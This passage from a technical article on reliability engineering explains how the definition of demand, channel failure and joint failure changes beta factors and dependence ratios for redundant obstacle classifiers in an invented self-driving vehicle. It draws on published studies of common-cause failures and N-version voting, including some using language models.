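| Both raise a false alarm | 20 | 160 | 0.125 |

All four figures are correct, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. Misses make up only 40 of each classifier's 300 errors, so the overall figure of 0.20 mostly reflects confusions and false alarms. The dependence ratio for misses is 20 when computed over the 2,000 obstacle frames and 100 when computed over all 10,000 frames.

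Suppose that a test summary gives only "beta = 0.20" and a miss rate of 2% for each classifier. An engineer designing a 1oo2 vehicle would multiply the two and expect it to miss 0.4% of obstacles, or 8 in 2,000. The true number is 16, so using the wrong beta makes the estimate dangerously optimistic. For a 2oo2 vehicle, the same beta makes the estimates somewhat pessimistic, because the engineer would expect 72 misses when there are 64, and 32 cases of needless braking when there are 20.

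| System | No braking for an obstacle | Braking or stopping in a clear lane |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 160 of 8,000 (2.0%) |
| 1oo2 | 16 (0.8%) | 300 (3.75%) |
| 2oo2 | 64 (3.2%) | 20 (0.25%) |
| Label comparator | 16 (0.8%) | 300 (3.75%) |

The comparator lets 48 wrong labels through. Sixteen are hazardous because the vehicle keeps driving towards an obstacle, 20 are confusions for which the vehicle still brakes, and 12 cause needless braking. The comparator also stops the vehicle on the 492 frames where the labels differ, 204 with an obstacle and 288 without.

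In the table, the comparator has the same results as 1oo2. Both systems let the vehicle continue only when both classifiers report "clear", so comparing the other labels makes no difference if "person" and "vehicle" lead to the same action. The comparator is useful only if the vehicle responds differently to people and vehicles. But then some of the 20 shared confusions may also be hazardous, which would raise the count from 16 to as many as 36.

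### From frames to encounters

The 2,000 obstacle frames come from 200 encounters of ten frames each. A classifier now fails an encounter if it has not reported an obstacle in three consecutive frames by the sixth frame, the last point when braking can prevent a collision. Each classifier fails eight encounters, including three that both fail. The beta factor is 3/8 = 0.375, and the joint failure rate is 1.5% per encounter.

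The beta factor is almost the same as for missed frames, but the joint failure rate has nearly doubled. The frame counts alone don't determine the new rate, because it also depends on how the misses cluster.

Counting encounters also shows how little evidence there is. With three joint failures in 200 encounters, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3% for the joint rate and from 0.09 to 0.76 for the beta factor.

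An encounter rate is easier to compare with a safety target. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) bases its argument on a single approach to a randomly chosen obstacle. In its example, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km and the road has less than one stationary object per 100 km, so the target is met if no more than one approach in 1,000 ends in a collision. At the same obstacle frequency, the invented vehicle's 1.5% would be 15 times that limit.

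The frequency of obstacles and the failure rate per approach are both uncertain, and the paper adds the probabilities that each figure is wrong. To support the final claim with 95% confidence, an engineer could establish each figure with 97.5% confidence.

### Published results that change with the count

Real failure records can give equally different figures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among the level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is, they found 54 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. Thirteen of these belonged to three common-cause events, in which nine, two and two transmitters failed. They calculated beta in three ways:

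| What the estimate measures | Calculation | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all failures that belong to a common-cause event | 13 / 54 | 0.24 |
| The same share, with each event counted as two failures | 6 / 47 | 0.13 |
| Chance that another given transmitter in a group of nine also fails | (9×8 + 2×1 + 2×1) / (8 × 54) | 0.18 |

The method that gives 0.24 can overstate dependence within a redundant pair, because the transmitters that failed together may not have been backups for one another. The method that gives 0.13 can understate it, because it counts a failure of nine transmitters as a failure of two. The value of 0.18 is closest in meaning to the beta factor for two classifiers, but it depends on the assumed group size.

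A definition can also change which design looks best. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three image networks and graded each way of mistaking one sign for another by severity. Level 0 is harmless, level 1 has minor effects, and level 2 may lead to a serious accident, for example when a car reads a speed limit of 30 as 80. The table compares two voting methods that add up the networks' weighted class probabilities and differ only in where the weights came from.

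| Source of the weights | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's measured risk | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |
| A language model's suggestion | 98.50% | 13 | 42 |

On the 6,315 test images, voting with the language model's weights produced about 95 errors, and voting with the risk-based weights produced about 101. But 55 of the 95 errors could affect safety, compared with 35 of the 101. Gao and colleagues describe the risk-based vote as the best on both accuracy and safety, although the other vote was slightly more accurate in their results.

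The choice of what to count as a demand had an even larger effect in the hazard-code experiment. Tunctürk and colleagues first treated every run as a demand and estimated from the three models' separate results that the vote would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of demands. When they treated each substance as one demand, the range became 4.8% to 41%. The actual vote failed once, in one of ten runs on acetone. It therefore failed on one of nine substances if a single bad run makes a substance a failure, and on none if most of a substance's runs have to be bad.

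### Writing the definition before the test

The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a short definition that covers the main points. In its example of a majority vote between three sensors, the demand is an encounter with a pedestrian, and a sensor fails if it does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to stop. The example covers only missed reactions, not false ones, and explicitly assumes independence. A definition for a real test needs more detail, which engineers can settle in six steps.

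1. **Name the architecture and the safe state.** Include what happens when a channel is missing or the vote has no winner. In the hazard-code experiment, the single failed vote occurred after a server error had removed one model's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, so one omitted code was enough to make the output wrong. In Gao and colleagues' majority vote, if all three networks disagreed, the system used the label from AlexNet, the least accurate of them. Two different wrong labels could therefore cause an error if one of them came from AlexNet. Engineers should also list any parts that the channels share. Hauge and colleagues describe several shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire, probably because air had remained in their common hydraulic supply after an overhaul. They recommend modelling such a supply as a separate component. A camera that feeds two classifiers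 needs the same treatment.

2. **Fix the demand.** State whether it is an encounter, a label request or a manoeuvre. If engineers have to count frames, they should leave enough distance between them. In estimating how much test data a car needs, Gottschalk and colleagues count one frame for every one to ten metres driven.

3. **Define one channel's failure.** This requires an answer key, a time limit and a rule for missing outputs and abstentions. If only hazardous errors count, someone also has to check the table that says which they are. Gao and colleagues rate reading a stop sign as "go right" as harmless in their table for German signs, but give level 1 to reading one as "front or right" in their table for Arabic signs. A car that fails to stop could be dangerous in either case.

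4. **Choose the joint event.** Derive it from the adjudicator's rule. Count dangerous outputs separately from needless stops, and for three channels record the triple failures as well as the pairs.

5. **Choose the denominator and the baseline.** For misses, the denominator is the number of demands with an obstacle. The baseline is the number of joint failures that independent channels would produce on the same demands, or on groups of demands of similar difficulty.

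6. **Keep the raw outputs.** If the log for the invented test recorded only "right" or "wrong" for each frame, it would give the beta of 0.20 but none of the other three. Even a log of every label would not give the encounter figures unless it also showed which frames belonged together.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong even with a careful baseline. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. They counted a joint failure when two programs failed the same test, even if their outputs differed. They predicted how many joint failures would occur if the programs failed independently, making separate predictions for ordinary tests and for edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs.

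They then report how many standard deviations the joint failures are above that prediction. This score averages 2.04 for ordinary tests and 3.39 for edge cases, so they conclude that failures coincide more on edge cases. But the score equals phi × √(T − 1), so it rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and that difference alone would make the score about 1.5 times as high for edge cases. It was 1.7 times as high, so most of the increase probably comes from the larger number of tests.

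Nogueira and colleagues' results also show why designers cannot choose a design from a dependence figure alone. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups from different models. Yet the same-model groups were right more often, 94% of the time compared with 91%. One likely reason is that strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial tests, so they supplied more of the same-model groups.

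### A completed definition

For the invented vehicle, a definition written before the test could read as follows:

Classifiers A and B each send a braking demand after reporting "person" or "vehicle" in three consecutive frames, and the vehicle brakes if either sends one (1oo2). A stopped vehicle is in a safe state. Each demand on the system is one encounter with a person or vehicle in the lane, from the moment the obstacle becomes visible until the vehicle has stopped or the lane is clear. A classifier fails if it has sent no braking demand by the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision. Confusing a person with a vehicle is not a failure, and a missing output counts as "clear". A coincident failure occurs when both classifiers fail in the same encounter. The test report gives the number of encounters, each classifier's failures and the coincident failures. It also gives the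 joint failure rate per encounter with a 95% confidence interval, the beta factor based on each classifier's failures, and the number of coincident failures expected under independence within the same set of encounters. False alarms are counted separately, per hour of driving in a clear lane. The engineers keep every label, score and time stamp, together with the vehicle's speed, braking command and encounter number. If the definition changes after the test begins, the report gives the results under both versions.

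In the 200 encounters, each classifier failed eight times, including three times when both failed, compared with 0.32 joint failures expected under independence. A reader can calculate the beta factor and the dependence ratio from these numbers.

The line that excuses confusions has to go if the planner treats people and vehicles differently.

### Signs of a poor definition

A beta factor quoted without its joint event is the clearest warning sign. In the invented test, the same two classifiers have beta factors of 0.125 and 0.40, so neither number is much use until the reader knows whether it refers to false alarms or misses. A dependence ratio quoted without its denominator has the same problem.

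A figure for a pair of channels is also not enough to support a safety claim about a majority vote of three. If the invented vehicle had a third classifier that also missed 40 obstacles and shared 16 of those misses with each of the other two, the majority vote could miss from 16 to 48 obstacles.

Hardware models have the same problem. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) set several failure models to the same pairwise beta and applied them to systems of up to 30 components. With a beta of 0.20 and 30 components, an average of 1.24 to 6.0 components failed together at the first failure, depending on the model.

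Their formulas also show the difference for three components. In one model, a shared cause always disables all three. In the other, every failure comes from a shock that disables each component with 20% probability. The pairwise beta is 0.20 in both models, but events that disable at least two components occur 2.6 times as often in the shock model.

Assessors should also be suspicious of a definition chosen after the counts are known. With the invented results, a supplier free to choose the definition could report any of four correct beta factors. The choice can affect the result even when nobody is trying to improve it. Hauge and colleagues did not know which transmitters belonged to the same redundant group, so they assumed groups of nine because nine had failed in the largest event. This was the smallest group size that fitted the data, and it gave the highest beta their third method could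 produce with equal groups. With groups of 20, the same records would give a beta of 0.07 instead of 0.18. Hauge and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this assumption.

A paper's calculation sometimes covers a different event from the one its text describes. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the hazard as a missed obstacle, but their calculation also includes degraded images that the detector fails to flag, even when there is no obstacle. An assessor therefore could not check their probability of 0.0016 by counting missed obstacles alone.

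A joint figure is irrelevant if one channel can decide the output by itself. Gao and colleagues also tested a weighted vote on the networks' labels, in which EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, more than the other two combined. The vote therefore always returned EfficientNetB0's label and failed whenever that label was wrong. The two accuracies should be identical, but the published figures are 97.13% for the vote and 98.13% for EfficientNetB0 alone, so one is probably a misprint. Although three networks were running, the system had no redundancy, and its failure rate could not have been predicted from any beta factor between them.
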